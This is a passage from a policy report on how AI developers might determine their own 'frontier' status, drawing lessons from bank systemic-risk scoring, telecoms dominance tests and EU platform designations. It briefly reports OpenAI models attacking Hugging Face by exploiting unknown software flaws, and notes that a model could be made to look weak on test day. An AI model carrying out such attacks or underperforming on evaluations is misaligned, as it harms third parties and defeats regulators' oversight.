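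The case could become the first test of SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. Its position isn't absurd, but the company wrote the rule, interpreted it and chose the tests.

A similar question came up in July, after OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face using several previously unknown software flaws. An expert told Fortune (2026) that, on a plain reading, the models had reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's specific questions about this but said it was carrying out a review with outside advisers. The definition of "critical" refers to flaws "of all severity levels", so one could argue that even a serious attack doesn't meet it.

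Large developers may therefore report numbers honestly and still choose whichever interpretation burdens them least. A regulator can more safely trust their compute figures than their judgements about whether a model is "at the frontier" or "critical".

Even for compute, the good record of large developers is limited evidence. Successful denials leave no public trace, so nobody can count them. The best-known companies also have the most to lose and attract the most scrutiny from journalists, researchers and former employees. A lesser-known developer just above 10^26 operations has a stronger reason to deny its status, and far fewer people would think to check.

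## Evidence from banking: fixed cut-offs, relative scores and how banks respond

Banks near a regulatory cut-off can also gain by appearing smaller than they are, and regulators have more than ten years of data on how these banks behave. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed to place extra duties on global systemically important banks, whose failure would do the most damage to the world's financial system.

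The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, a chapter of the international rules that central banks and supervisors write, gives two reasons for singling out systemically important banks. A bank doesn't bear all the damage its failure would do to others, so it may take more risk than is good for the system. Investors may also expect the government to rescue a very large bank, which makes them less careful about lending to it and encourages it to take even more risk.

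The main extra duty is a capital surcharge. The bank must fund more of its business with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything.

The score that decides a bank's status measures how much damage its failure would do, not how likely it is to fail. A bank therefore can't get off the list by showing that it is very safe, just as an AI developer can't use its safeguards to contest its status in the EU.

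### How the Basel score works

The Basel Committee uses five categories, each worth 20% of the score.

| Category | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures, roughly everything on which the bank could lose money |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities outside the home country |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms, and securities issued |
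| Substitutability | Payments, safekeeping of assets, underwriting and trading that customers would struggle to get elsewhere |
| Complexity | Privately negotiated derivatives, assets that are hard to value, and securities held for trading or sale |

For each indicator in these categories, the bank's amount is divided by the total for a sample of banks and multiplied by 10,000:

indicator score = 10,000 × bank's amount / sample total

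Suppose a bank accounts for 4% of the sample total in size, 3% in cross-border activity, 2% in interconnectedness, 1% in substitutability and 5% in complexity. Its category scores are 400, 300, 200, 100 and 500, and its overall score is the average, 300. The cut-off for systemic importance is 130. Banks above it face a surcharge on their risk-weighted assets, which count each asset according to its riskiness. The surcharge starts at 1% and rises by half a percentage point for each further 100 points of score, with larger steps at the top, so a score of 300 brings a surcharge of 1.5%. If the bank has $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, it needs an extra $15 billion of capital.

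The sample includes the world's 75 largest banks, any others that were on the previous year's list, and some that national supervisors add. Supervisors can put a bank that scores below 130 on the list, but the Committee expects this to be rare and wants documented evidence. It asks for stronger justification when a bank's home supervisor proposes a lower requirement, or a foreign supervisor proposes a higher one, than when either proposes the opposite. This is a sensible precaution against governments that favour their own banks or penalise foreign ones, and a country judging its own AI companies would also be tempted to favour them.

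This definition is relative, yet banks can apply it to themselves. Large US banks calculate their own scores every year using a standard report and global totals that the Federal Reserve publishes, so they don't have to guess what their competitors are doing.

### When every bank grows by 10%

The United States uses the Basel score, which it calls method 1, to decide which banks are systemically important. It then calculates a second score, method 2, and applies the higher of the two resulting surcharges. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal to revise this system, explains how the two methods differ.

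Method 2 multiplies most of a bank's indicators by fixed coefficients, based on global totals from 2012 and 2013, instead of dividing them by the current year's totals. It also replaces the substitutability category with a measure of short-term wholesale funding, which is money from professional lenders who can withdraw it quickly. The score for this measure is 350 times the bank's weighted short-term wholesale funding divided by its risk-weighted assets.

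Suppose the fixed coefficients give the same bank 400 points and its funding gives it 100, and that every bank in the world then grows by 10% in every respect.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's average share of the sample totals | 3% | 3% |
| Basel score (method 1) | 300 | 300 |
| Method 2, part with fixed coefficients | 400 | 440 |
| Method 2, funding part | 100 | 100 |
| Method 2 score | 500 | 540 |
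| Surcharge under method 2 | 2.5% | 3.0% |

The bank and the sample grew at the same rate, so the Basel score stays the same. The funding part of the method 2 score also stays the same, because it is a ratio and both of its numbers grew by 10%. The rest of the method 2 score rises by 10%, which moves the bank into the next band. The bank now faces a higher percentage on risk-weighted assets that have grown to $1.1 trillion, so its surcharge rises from $25 billion to $33 billion. At the old percentage, it would have been $27.5 billion.

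The relative score has the opposite problem. If this bank stays the same size and every other bank shrinks by 10%, its share rises from 3% to about 3.3% and its Basel score rises to 332, which puts it in a higher bucket. If all banks double in size, every score stays the same, even if a failure would do twice as much damage.

The Federal Reserve chose fixed coefficients in 2015 so that a bank's method 2 score would depend only on its own activities. The bank could then plan ahead and know which actions would lower its surcharge. Some people prefer fixed compute thresholds for AI for much the same reason. The Federal Reserve recognised at the time that inflation and economic growth could raise scores, and said it would review the coefficients periodically.

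From the end of 2019 to the end of 2024, the combined method 2 scores of the eight American banks on the list rose by 18%, while their method 1 scores fell by 3%. Migliorato (2025) reported in *JP Morgan attracts bigger add-on from Fed’s G-Sib scoring* that JPMorgan's American surcharge was double its Basel surcharge. On December 2, 2026, Walker (2026) found in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* that six American banks faced higher surcharges at home than under the Basel method.

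### The proposed correction

The Federal Reserve now describes systemic risk as "inherently a relative concept". Its March 2026 proposal would divide the fixed coefficients by 1.2, which lowers that part of the score by about 17%. The Federal Reserve would then adjust them every year for growth in the American economy, including inflation, using a three-year average. If the economy in the example also grew by 10%, this adjustment would eventually bring the bank's score back down from 540 to 500. The coefficients wouldn't go up in a long recession, because higher surcharges could make it worse.

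This is a compromise between a relative definition and an absolute threshold. The cut-off moves with a public statistic that no single bank controls and that is easier to forecast than the balance sheets of 75 competitors.

The choice of statistic and starting date is still disputed because the results differ so much. In *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* (2026), the Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, calls for an adjustment for all growth since the end of 2012, which it puts at 91%. That would mean dividing the coefficients by 1.91, a cut of about 48%. By contrast, *Surcharge of the light-touch brigade*, a Risk.net article, warns that growth indexing is strongly deregulatory. If the Federal Reserve had used it since 2015, the coefficients would have fallen by 39.4% by 2025.

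The banks also disagree with one another. The proposal would measure short-term funding in dollars instead of as a share of risk-weighted assets. According to *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026), Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley support the change, while JPMorgan and Bank of America have raised concerns. Such a change can reverse the ranking of two banks. Suppose Bank X has $200 billion of this funding and $1.8 trillion in risk-weighted assets, while Bank Y has $120 billion and $600 billion. On the current measure, X scores 39 and Y scores 70, but X would score higher if the measure counted dollars alone. AI developers would have similar reasons to argue over which benchmarks go into a capability index and how much each one counts.

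The proposal isn't final, but Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, testified on December 1 that she expected the Federal Reserve to finish the surcharge rule shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). The Federal Reserve is also working on a separate plan to update its fixed-dollar thresholds every five years. Bowman said some of them had not changed in four decades. Bautzer's *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* (2026) reported in June that banks hope regulators will also tie the size thresholds for stricter capital rules to economic growth.

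### Banks that shrink in December

The current scores depend mostly on figures from a single date, the end of the financial year. A bank can therefore lower its score by cutting back in December and expanding again in January, a practice known as window dressing.

In the European Central Bank working paper *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*, Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2019) found that systemically important banks reduce a range of activities at year-end, which lowers their capital requirements. The reductions were larger at banks with more to gain from a lower score and at banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust. A general seasonal slowdown would not obviously produce this pattern. Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021) also found evidence of window dressing among banks in the European Union. In the United States, Berry, Khan and Rezende (2020) found that scores were lower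 in the fourth quarter than in the rest of the year, mainly because of derivatives, which banks can cancel against one another without shrinking their ordinary lending.

Banks have other reasons to look smaller in December, such as leverage limits and levies based on year-end figures, so the surcharge probably doesn't explain all of the effect. But even a small reduction can be worthwhile for a bank near the edge of a bucket. Suppose a bank has a score of 333, of which 40 points come from derivatives. If it cuts its derivatives by 10% at the end of December, its score falls to 329, just inside the lower bucket. Its surcharge then drops by half a percentage point, which reduces its capital requirement by $5 billion if its risk-weighted assets are $1 trillion.

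This distorts the ranking as well as the surcharges. A bank that can easily shrink for a few days looks less important than an equally important bank that can't.

In March 2024, the Basel Committee proposed that banks report averages over the year instead of year-end figures. The American proposal would also average daily or monthly values for several indicators. In the example, a cut that lasts only for December would lower the twelve-month average by a third of a point, and the score would still round to 333. To lower its score by the full 4 points, the bank would have to hold fewer derivatives all year, which is the result regulators want.

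The Federal Reserve also proposes narrower bands, so that a bank gains less by moving from one to the next. With bands 20 points wide and steps of 0.1 percentage points, the same manoeuvre would save at most $1 billion. Frontier status under the American AI laws is a much larger step, because all the basic duties start at once.

An AI developer can't window-dress its training compute in the same way, because the total for a model never goes down. It can more easily shift revenue and spending from one calendar year to the next, and it could make a model look weak on the day of a test. A regulator that relied on capability tests would therefore need results from several dates or unannounced tests.

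### The Oversight Council's four designations

American regulators can also extend this kind of supervision to companies that aren't banks. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set up the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators led by the Treasury secretary. The Council can designate a company for supervision by the Federal Reserve if the company's distress or activities could threaten the country's financial stability.

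Under its 2012 guidance, the Council first applied a numerical filter. It looked more closely at companies that had at least $50 billion in assets and crossed one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion in debt. The Council then studied each company individually and offered it a hearing. Designation required the votes of two-thirds of the members, including the Treasury secretary.

| Company | Designated | How it lost the status |
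|---|---|---|
| AIG, an insurer | July 2013 | The Council released it in September 2017 |
| GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric | July 2013 | The Council released it in June 2016, after it had shrunk |
| Prudential Financial, an insurer | September 2013 | The Council released it in October 2018 |
| MetLife, an insurer | December 2014 | A federal court overturned the designation in March 2016 |

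In April 2015, General Electric announced that it would sell most of GE Capital. By the time the Council released GE Capital from designation, the unit had cut its assets by more than half and relied far less on short-term borrowing. Designation was one reason for the sale, but General Electric also wanted to concentrate on manufacturing. Still, GE Capital became less dangerous to the financial system, so this was a success for the policy even though it left one fewer company under supervision.

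MetLife went to court instead. Judge Rosemary Collyer found the designation arbitrary and capricious for two main reasons. The Council had said in its guidance that it would consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but then assumed MetLife's distress without assessing how likely it was. It had also refused to consider what designation would cost the company. The government appealed but dropped the case in January 2018, under a new administration.

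The first of these reasons also matters for AI criteria. The Council had promised an assessment and didn't carry it out. A regulator that promised to assess how likely a developer's models were to cause harm, but then designated the developer based on capabilities alone, could lose in the same way. The Basel Committee avoids this argument by stating from the start that the likelihood of failure doesn't count.

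Designation can also be slow. The Council made its first designations three years after Congress gave it the power, and the MetLife case took 15 months to reach a judgment. Developers can release several generations of AI models in that time.

Prudential's release left no company with this status, and the Council is not known to have designated another since. Prudential had not shrunk nearly as much as GE Capital, so its release seems to have had more to do with a change in the Council's views than with a change in the company. In 2019, the Council adopted guidance that made designation close to a last resort and required it to analyze the costs and benefits and how likely the company was to get into trouble. It dropped both requirements in 2023, after another change of administration. The Dodd-Frank Act still gives the Council the power to designate companies, but whether the Council uses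 it depends heavily on who is in office.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the $250 billion line

The Dodd-Frank Act originally required stricter standards for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018, Congress raised this threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply some of the standards to banks with at least $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, failed in March 2023.

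Silicon Valley Bank had bought long-term securities that lost value when interest rates rose. According to the Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026), 94% of its deposits were above the insured limit, and many belonged to technology companies with similar investors. On March 8, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss and tried to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more. Together, the actual and expected withdrawals equaled about two-thirds of its assets. Regulators closed the bank on March 10.

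The higher cut-off had spared the bank some important rules. In a review in April 2023, the Federal Reserve calculated that the liquidity rule in force before the changes would have required the bank to hold more cash and easily sold assets. The bank would have been about 9% short of the requirement in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. The bank had roughly tripled in size between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021, but because of transition periods it wouldn't have faced its first supervisory stress test until 2024. The revenue tier in California's AI law has a similar delay.

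It is less clear how much the cut-off contributed to the failure. Filling a 17% gap in liquid assets would not have covered withdrawals on that scale, though stricter rules might have made the bank change course earlier. The Federal Reserve also blamed the managers in its 2023 review, describing "a textbook case of mismanagement by the bank", as quoted in a senators' letter published by the Senate Banking Committee.

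The supervisors were at fault too. Bowman's *Modernizing financial regulation* points out that the bank was already under Federal Reserve supervision and had dozens of unresolved supervisory findings when it failed. An outside review by the consultancy Starling concluded that supervisory staff knew or should have known about the main weaknesses by March 2022. It found that they delayed because they were afraid to act unless they were certain, and because it was unclear who had the authority to decide. The review also found that the 2018 changes hadn't caused these delays.

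That last finding is controversial. Bowman had called for the review herself, and she announced its initial findings in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings* (September 2026). Months earlier, three senators had objected to the review in letters described in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Gallego, Colleagues Push Fed Vice Chair Bowman on Troubling Leadership* (2026). They wrote that several government reviews had already found deregulation to be a key contributor to the 2023 bank failures, that Bowman had voted for that deregulation, and that the new review might shift the blame. Appel (2026), in *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed*, also argues that decisions by the Federal Reserve's board made the failure possible. The findings are also preliminary. Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights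 for later*, describes them as an assessment of three earlier government reviews.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Starling's finding concerns why supervisors were slow to act on what they knew. It doesn't settle whether the bank would have been safer under the stricter liquidity and capital rules. The Federal Reserve's 2023 calculation suggests it would have been, at least somewhat.

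A relative score wouldn't have flagged Silicon Valley Bank either. Its $209 billion in assets would be 1.3% of the sample total, the share that gives a score of 130, only if the world's largest banks had about $16 trillion between them, and they have several times that. The authorities treated the bank as systemically important only after it had failed, when the government used an exception for systemic risk on March 12 to protect all of its depositors, including those above the insured limit.

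This strengthens the case for light duties on AI developers below the main threshold. Silicon Valley Bank was below the $250 billion line, but its supervisors still had its records and the power to intervene. A developer just below California's compute threshold doesn't have to file anything, so state officials would be less likely to notice a problem there.

### Companies that want the status

Systemic importance can also benefit a bank, because investors lend at lower interest rates to banks they expect the government to rescue.

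Brewer and Jagtiani (2013) tried to measure what banks would pay for this advantage. Using American bank mergers from 1991 to 2004, they compared prices in deals that took the buyer past a size commonly thought "too big to fail" with those in other deals. They estimated that buyers paid at least $15 billion extra, or almost $2 billion per deal, in the eight mergers that created banks with over $100 billion in assets. Stock and bond investors also reacted well to these mergers.

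The extra price may partly reflect other benefits of size, such as more power over prices, which are hard to separate from the hope of a rescue. Also, no regulator had formally given these banks the status, and the capital surcharge didn't exist yet, so they could expect the benefit without the duties. MetLife went to court over a status that brought new supervision and no promise of a rescue. Both cases fit the idea that companies want a status when its benefits outweigh its burdens.

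The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act goes further and lets companies apply for designation. Under the act, European financial regulators designate technology suppliers, such as cloud companies, as critical if many banks and insurers depend on them. The regulators published their first list, of 19 suppliers, in November 2025. A supplier that isn't on the list can submit a reasoned request to be added, and the regulators have six months to decide. A smaller cloud company might apply so that it could tell banks it gets the same scrutiny as its largest competitors. The rule shows that lawmakers thought some companies might want to be designated, but it isn't evidence that many do.

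The same is probably true of some AI developers, since the word "frontier" helps them sell products and recruit staff. Regulators can use the application to check a developer's claim to be at the frontier, because applying, unlike advertising, requires the company to hand over evidence.

### What carries over to AI

The incentives are similar in the two industries, but fixed numbers go out of date much faster in AI. American regulators are now correcting for an 18% rise in bank scores over five years, while the training compute of leading models grew by that much every few weeks up to 2024.

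Data on banks are much easier to check than data on AI developers. Banks have audited accounts, and American banks with at least $100 billion in assets report in detail on systemic risk every quarter, on a standard form. Under the Basel rules, banks with exposures above €200 billion must publish their indicators. The Basel Committee (2025) also publishes the sample totals and each bank's figures, so banks and outsiders can repeat the calculation. AI developers have no common reporting form, and outsiders rarely have the figures to check their claims in this way.

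Better reporting would help, but the Basel formula would still be hard to copy because it relies on adding up loans or payments across banks. Regulators could add up developers' compute or spending in the same way, but a total of their benchmark scores would mean very little. A capability score would have to compare models in some other way, such as by their distance from the best one.

The group of leading banks is also stable enough for a yearly list. In 2025, no bank joined or left the group, and only three changed buckets, according to Finadium's *Basel Committee details additional indicators in G-SIB assessment* (2025). AI developers can change places within months, so a yearly list of leading developers could be wrong for much of the year.

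Finally, there are far fewer frontier developers than large banks, so even a published total can reveal information about individual developers. Suppose three developers have used 5, 3 and 2 × 10^26 operations on their largest models, and a regulator publishes only the total of 10 × 10^26. The largest developer can subtract its own figure and learn that its two rivals used 5 × 10^26 between them. If it has a good estimate of one rival's figure, it can then estimate the other's. The regulator could instead collect the figures in confidence and tell each developer only whether it has frontier status, but then nobody outside the regulator could check the calculation.

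## Evidence from telecoms: who decides that a firm is dominant

Telecoms regulators have spent more than 40 years deciding which companies are powerful enough to need special duties. The duties are needed because a new phone company depends on its largest competitor. If almost everyone is a customer of the old national monopoly, nobody will join a newcomer whose phones can't reach those customers. The monopoly could refuse to connect the newcomer's calls, or charge so much that the newcomer fails.

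The law therefore makes powerful companies connect their rivals on reasonable terms, and sometimes limits their prices. European law calls this kind of strength significant market power. The US government broke up AT&T in 1984 over a similar concern. *Analyzing Telecommunications Market Competition* (Jamison, Berg and Jiang, 2009) explains that the Department of Justice believed AT&T was using its control of local telephone lines to shut out competitors in other markets, mainly long distance.

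A company's market share depends on where the market's boundaries are drawn. In 1994, AT&T carried 58.6% of American long-distance minutes, but its subsidiary Alascom had a monopoly in the remote Alaskan Bush. AT&T argued that the Bush brought in less than 0.05% of the industry's revenue and shouldn't affect its status. In *Competition and Asymmetric Regulation in Long-Distance Telecommunications*, an earlier version of which AT&T submitted to its regulator, Kaserman and Mayo warn that defining a market too narrowly tends to overstate a company's power. The warning is sound, but defining it too broadly understates that power, and a company that wants to avoid duties will prefer that mistake. An AI developer that chooses which benchmarks to compare itself on could understate its position in the same way.

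### Europe's 25% presumption

In a directive on connecting networks, the European Union (1997) presumed that a company had significant market power if it had more than 25% of a particular telecoms market in the area where it was authorised to operate. The company then had to meet all reasonable requests for access to its network. National regulators could exempt a company above 25% or include one below it, much as the European Commission can with AI models under the AI Act. Market power also depended on other factors, such as a company's turnover relative to the size of the market.

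Because market share is relative, a company could lose its status under the fixed 25% threshold when its rivals grew. Market share was also a crude measure of power. If one company had 70% of a market and another had 30%, the rule applied to both, although the smaller one could hardly set prices against a rival more than twice its size. If five companies had 20% each, the rule applied to none of them, even if each controlled something the others needed.

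The legislation also fixed the areas in which regulators measured shares. De Streel's *The New Concept of “Significant Market Power”* lists four main ones: fixed telephony, mobile telephony, leased lines and interconnection between national networks. This made the rule easy to apply, since a company that knew the total sales in an area could work out its own share. But lawmakers had not based the areas on which services customers could substitute for one another, so a company's share of one might be a poor measure of its power over prices.

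### The dominance test

The EU replaced this system in 2002. The European Commission describes the old approach as "more mechanistic" and the new one as economic. Significant market power now means the same as dominance in competition law, the ability to act largely independently of competitors and customers. A regulator must impose duties on a company it finds dominant, and must withdraw them if no company in the market is dominant. In competition cases, a share above 50% is normally strong evidence of dominance, so the company with 30% in the example would usually not count as dominant.

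The first steps of a market review are still much as they were in the European Commission's *Market reviews under the EU Regulatory Framework (2nd report)* (2007). Under the European Electronic Communications Code of 2018, a review works like this:

1. The national regulator defines a market by asking what customers could switch to and which other companies could start supplying them.
2. It checks that the market has lasting barriers to entry, isn't moving towards effective competition, and has problems that competition law alone can't fix. Together, these conditions are known as the three-criteria test.
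3. It decides whether any company is dominant, alone or jointly with others.
4. It chooses duties that address the problem, such as giving rivals access or limiting prices.
5. It consults the public and sends its draft to the Commission, the other national regulators and their joint European body, which normally have one month to comment.
6. If the Commission seriously doubts the market definition or the finding on dominance, it can hold up the draft for two more months and then require the regulator to withdraw it.
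7. The regulator reviews the market again within five years, or six if it gets an extension.

The company under review supplies much of the data but doesn't decide any of these steps. The Commission's veto is also useful because a national regulator may be tempted to protect a national company. But under this process a company can't calculate its status in advance, as it roughly could under the 25% rule.

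On January 21, 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Networks Act, a directly applicable regulation that would replace the Code (Genna, 2026, *The Digital Network Act proposal*). It would leave the test for dominance largely unchanged. *The DNA explained* (Cullen International, 2026) reports that the proposal keeps the three-criteria test but would require regulators to try lighter duties before more intrusive ones. The proposal would also make a standard EU-wide wholesale product the default way of giving rivals access. After more than 20 years of market reviews, the Commission is not proposing to return to a fixed market share. That is some evidence that the reviews are workable, although the Commission would probably be reluctant to abandon a system in which it holds a veto.

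### Mobile networks with 100% of their market

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, applied the dominance test to mobile call termination, which means connecting a call to the person being called. The caller's phone company pays that person's network for this service. Ofcom asked whether a small but lasting price rise would make so many customers switch to an alternative that it would be unprofitable.

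Ofcom found that callers had no adequate alternative, because they couldn't choose the network of the person they were calling and no other network could deliver the call. It concluded that each mobile network was a separate market in which the operator had a 100% share. It also found high barriers to entry, no buyers strong enough to bargain the charges down, and prices above the competitive level. Ofcom imposed price controls on mobile termination until April 1, 2011.

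A network with 10% of Britain's mobile customers would have looked small under a rule based on its share of all customers, but it had a monopoly over calls to those customers. Once Ofcom had defined the market as calls to a single network, it didn't need to calculate the network's share. Nearly all the judgement went into defining the market, and self-assessment would leave that step to the company.

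### How AT&T lost its status

Since 1980, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator, has classed phone companies with market power as dominant and the rest as non-dominant. It classed AT&T as dominant because the company had about 90% of long-distance revenue and some 80% of the country's local lines. AT&T's new rivals were classed as non-dominant and got lighter rules. According to the Los Angeles Times (1995), AT&T had to wait between two weeks and 45 days to change its prices. It also had to justify them with cost data and file several kinds of regular report.

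AT&T was still classified as dominant after the 1984 breakup took away its local lines. On September 22, 1993, the company asked the FCC to reclassify it as non-dominant, and the FCC agreed on October 12, 1995. Jamison and colleagues set out the evidence the FCC used.

| What the FCC examined | What it found |
|---|---|
| Market share | A fall from about 90% in 1984 to 55.2% of revenue and 58.6% of minutes in 1994 |
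| Rivals' capacity | MCI and Sprint could take over 15% of AT&T's 1993 traffic overnight, and AT&T's largest rivals could take almost two-thirds within a year for $660 million |
| Customers' willingness to switch | As many as 20% of AT&T's residential customers changed company at least once a year |
| Costs, size and resources | Any advantages AT&T had here wouldn't necessarily give it market power |

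Some participants argued that a share of nearly 60% was enough to show dominance. The FCC disagreed, largely because AT&T's rivals had spare capacity. Suppose a call sold for 10 cents and cost AT&T 6 cents to carry. A 5% price rise would lift its profit per call from 4 cents to 4.5 cents. Its total profit would then fall if it lost more than about 11% of its calls, and MCI and Sprint could have absorbed more than that immediately. At these invented prices, AT&T could not profitably raise its price if enough customers were willing to leave, despite its large share. Europe's 25% presumption would have favored finding AT&T dominant.

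Much of this evidence came from AT&T itself, including the studies of how often customers switched. The capacity figures were also AT&T's, but the FCC noted that nobody disputed them. That gives the figures some support, because MCI and Sprint knew their own networks and had little reason to help a competitor escape regulation. An AI regulator could let rivals comment on a developer's account of its position. But a rival would often have to reveal something about its own internal models to correct a mistake, so its silence would be weaker evidence.

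The FCC's decision had a gap that matters for AI. In *Petition for Rulemaking to Reclassify AT&T Corp. as Having Dominant Carrier Status* (1997), the FCC recalls evidence that AT&T, MCI and Sprint had raised their basic rates in lock-step. It had decided that this didn't show AT&T could raise prices alone, and that any silent coordination was an industry-wide problem. That reasoning is correct for a test of one company's power, but the higher rates were just as bad for customers as if only one company had raised them.

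AT&T also made promises to ease the change. It offered low-income customers a 15% discount for three years and agreed to give five days' notice of larger increases in residential rates. The Los Angeles Times reported that the FCC changed course after AT&T had promised special plans for poor customers and those who made few calls. The FCC said the promises were not decisive, but it accepted them and ordered AT&T to comply. AT&T was therefore no longer classed as dominant but still had a few duties that its competitors didn't have.

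AT&T's status also varied by service and by place. Its international services remained classified as dominant until May 1996, when commissioner James Quello argued that keeping the status would only burden the company unfairly. Kaserman and Mayo report that 15 states still regulated AT&T differently from its rivals after the federal decision.

Restoring AT&T's dominant status proved harder than removing it. On December 31, 1996, two consumer groups asked the FCC to classify AT&T as dominant again. The agency refused in October 1997 because it saw no new evidence that justified another examination. A company that had grown stronger since losing the classification would therefore have kept its lighter duties until an outsider gathered enough evidence to reopen the case.

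### Size tiers for network security

Britain uses a much simpler rule to protect its networks from attacks and failures. It sorts public telecoms providers into three tiers by turnover so that they deal with security risks in proportion to their commercial scale, as Bird & Bird's *Telecoms and connectivity* explains.

| Tier | Relevant yearly turnover |
|---|---|
| 1 | £1 billion or more |
| 2 | From £50 million to just under £1 billion |
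| 3 | Less than £50 million |

The government's code of practice gives detailed guidance on security measures, mainly for the first two tiers. Providers in the third tier still have legal duties to keep their networks secure. The government published a draft revised code on June 3, 2026. It keeps the 2022 definitions of Tiers 1 and 2, according to *EM to Draft Revised Telecommunications CoP*, a memorandum from the technology ministry (DSIT).

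A provider can work out its tier from its own accounts, without anyone having to define a market or study its rivals. Turnover is also a fairly good guide to potential harm, because a network that earns more usually serves more people, who would lose their connection if it failed. It is a much weaker guide for AI, as the earlier example of a laboratory funded by investors showed.

Britain has therefore used both kinds of rule in the same industry. Ofcom compared companies with the alternatives their customers had when it wanted to control prices, while the government uses a fixed measure of size for security. This makes sense because a rival's growth can protect customers from high prices, but it doesn't make other companies' networks safer.

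### Platforms that report on themselves

The EU has adapted these ideas for large online platforms in a way that gives the regulator less work at the start. Under the Digital Markets Act, which deals with competition, a "gatekeeper" is a company that controls an important route between businesses and their customers. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets fixed thresholds, such as €7.5 billion in yearly EU turnover and 45 million monthly users in the EU for a service such as a search engine or app store. The company must notify the Commission within two months of meeting the thresholds, and can argue at the same time that it isn't a gatekeeper.

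Companies have used this right with mixed results. In February 2024, the Commission accepted after an investigation that Apple's iMessage should not be covered. It rejected the argument of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the EU's General Court upheld that decision in July 2024. The Commission can also designate a company below the thresholds after an investigation.

Under the Digital Services Act, which deals with illegal content and risks to users, platforms and search engines must publish their average monthly users in the EU every six months. The Commission can designate a service on this number alone if it is at least 45 million, about a tenth of the EU population. It made its first 19 designations in April 2023, using figures that the companies had to publish by February 17 of that year (European Commission (2023)).

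Even a count of users can be disputed, as in the case of the fashion retailer Zalando. Zalando sells its own stock and also lets other sellers use its site, but only the second activity makes it an online platform under the law. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025), the Commission counted more than 83 million users. Zalando estimated about 30 million from the value of the other sellers' sales.

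Sales are a poor measure here because the law counts people who see a seller's information, whether or not they buy anything. A customer who looks at another seller's coat and then buys Zalando's own still counts. Zalando would pass 45 million if just over 54% of its visitors had seen another seller's offer. It couldn't separate those visitors from the rest, so the General Court allowed the Commission to count everyone. Zalando said it would appeal (Brandstätter, 2025, *Zalando to appeal court judgement on EU digital service law categorization*).

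The court's approach gives companies a reason to keep good records, since a company that can't prove the smaller number gets the larger one. A similar rule for AI could count all of a developer's later training towards its compute total unless the developer could show which part a law excluded.

OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU for the six months to March 2026, about three and a half times the threshold for designation. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot to be designated as one. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to minors, elections and users' mental health (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, 2026).

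The Commission still took more than ten months to decide, having begun its assessment by October 22, 2025 (Euronews, 2025). Neither the number nor the basic category seems to have been in much doubt. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that OpenAI's own reports had treated ChatGPT as a search engine since 2024.

It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web. Most people mainly use the chat function, and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating that function as a related system whose risks OpenAI must also assess. They also think a gatekeeper designation is no longer far-fetched, though OpenAI would have to meet further conditions.

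### Why a dominance test suits prices better than catastrophes

A telecoms regulator can reasonably take two years over a decision because most of its mistakes are reversible. If it leaves a powerful company unregulated for too long, customers overpay and rivals may struggle, but it can cut prices later. A company that is regulated for too long responds more slowly to its competitors. The harm that frontier AI rules are meant to prevent could be irreversible, so it is riskier to leave a developer without duties until a full review is finished.

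Such reviews are even less suitable for AI because it changes so quickly. A regulator that completed a five-year review of AI in December 2021 would have produced its list almost a year before ChatGPT was released, and the next list would be due only now. The regulator could review the market earlier, but each review would require a new definition, new data and a new round of comments.

A deeper problem than speed is that a dominance test removes duties when competition arrives. This is right for telecoms, where competitors keep prices down. But if three developers had equally dangerous models, none would be dominant, and a regulator that followed the telecoms rule would have to lift the duties from all three. Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a clear lead also lapses once competitors catch up. A dominance test could help an outside body decide whether one developer has such a lead,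 but it is a poor way to decide who should have safety duties.

The order of steps in a market review is more useful for AI than the dominance test. Ofcom had to decide what it was comparing before it could measure any firm's share. An AI regulator that uses a relative definition could publish its benchmarks and cutoff, take comments on them, and only then collect developers' results. Developers would still argue over the benchmarks, but they would have to do it before they knew exactly where their rivals stood.

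## Which rules still work when the self-assessment is wrong?

Developers will sometimes misjudge their frontier status under any definition, so lawmakers have to decide whether they would rather risk missing a dangerous model or burdening a developer whose model is harmless. Brundage and colleagues call these mistakes false negatives and false positives, and expect people to differ over how many of each they will tolerate.

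### The cost of each error

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues for covering too many systems rather than too few. If a law only requires developers to register systems above a compute or cost threshold, registering a harmless one does very little damage, and the government learns much more about what developers are building. The argument applies only to procedural duties like registration. A rule that stopped companies from deploying certain models would need a careful comparison of harms and benefits.

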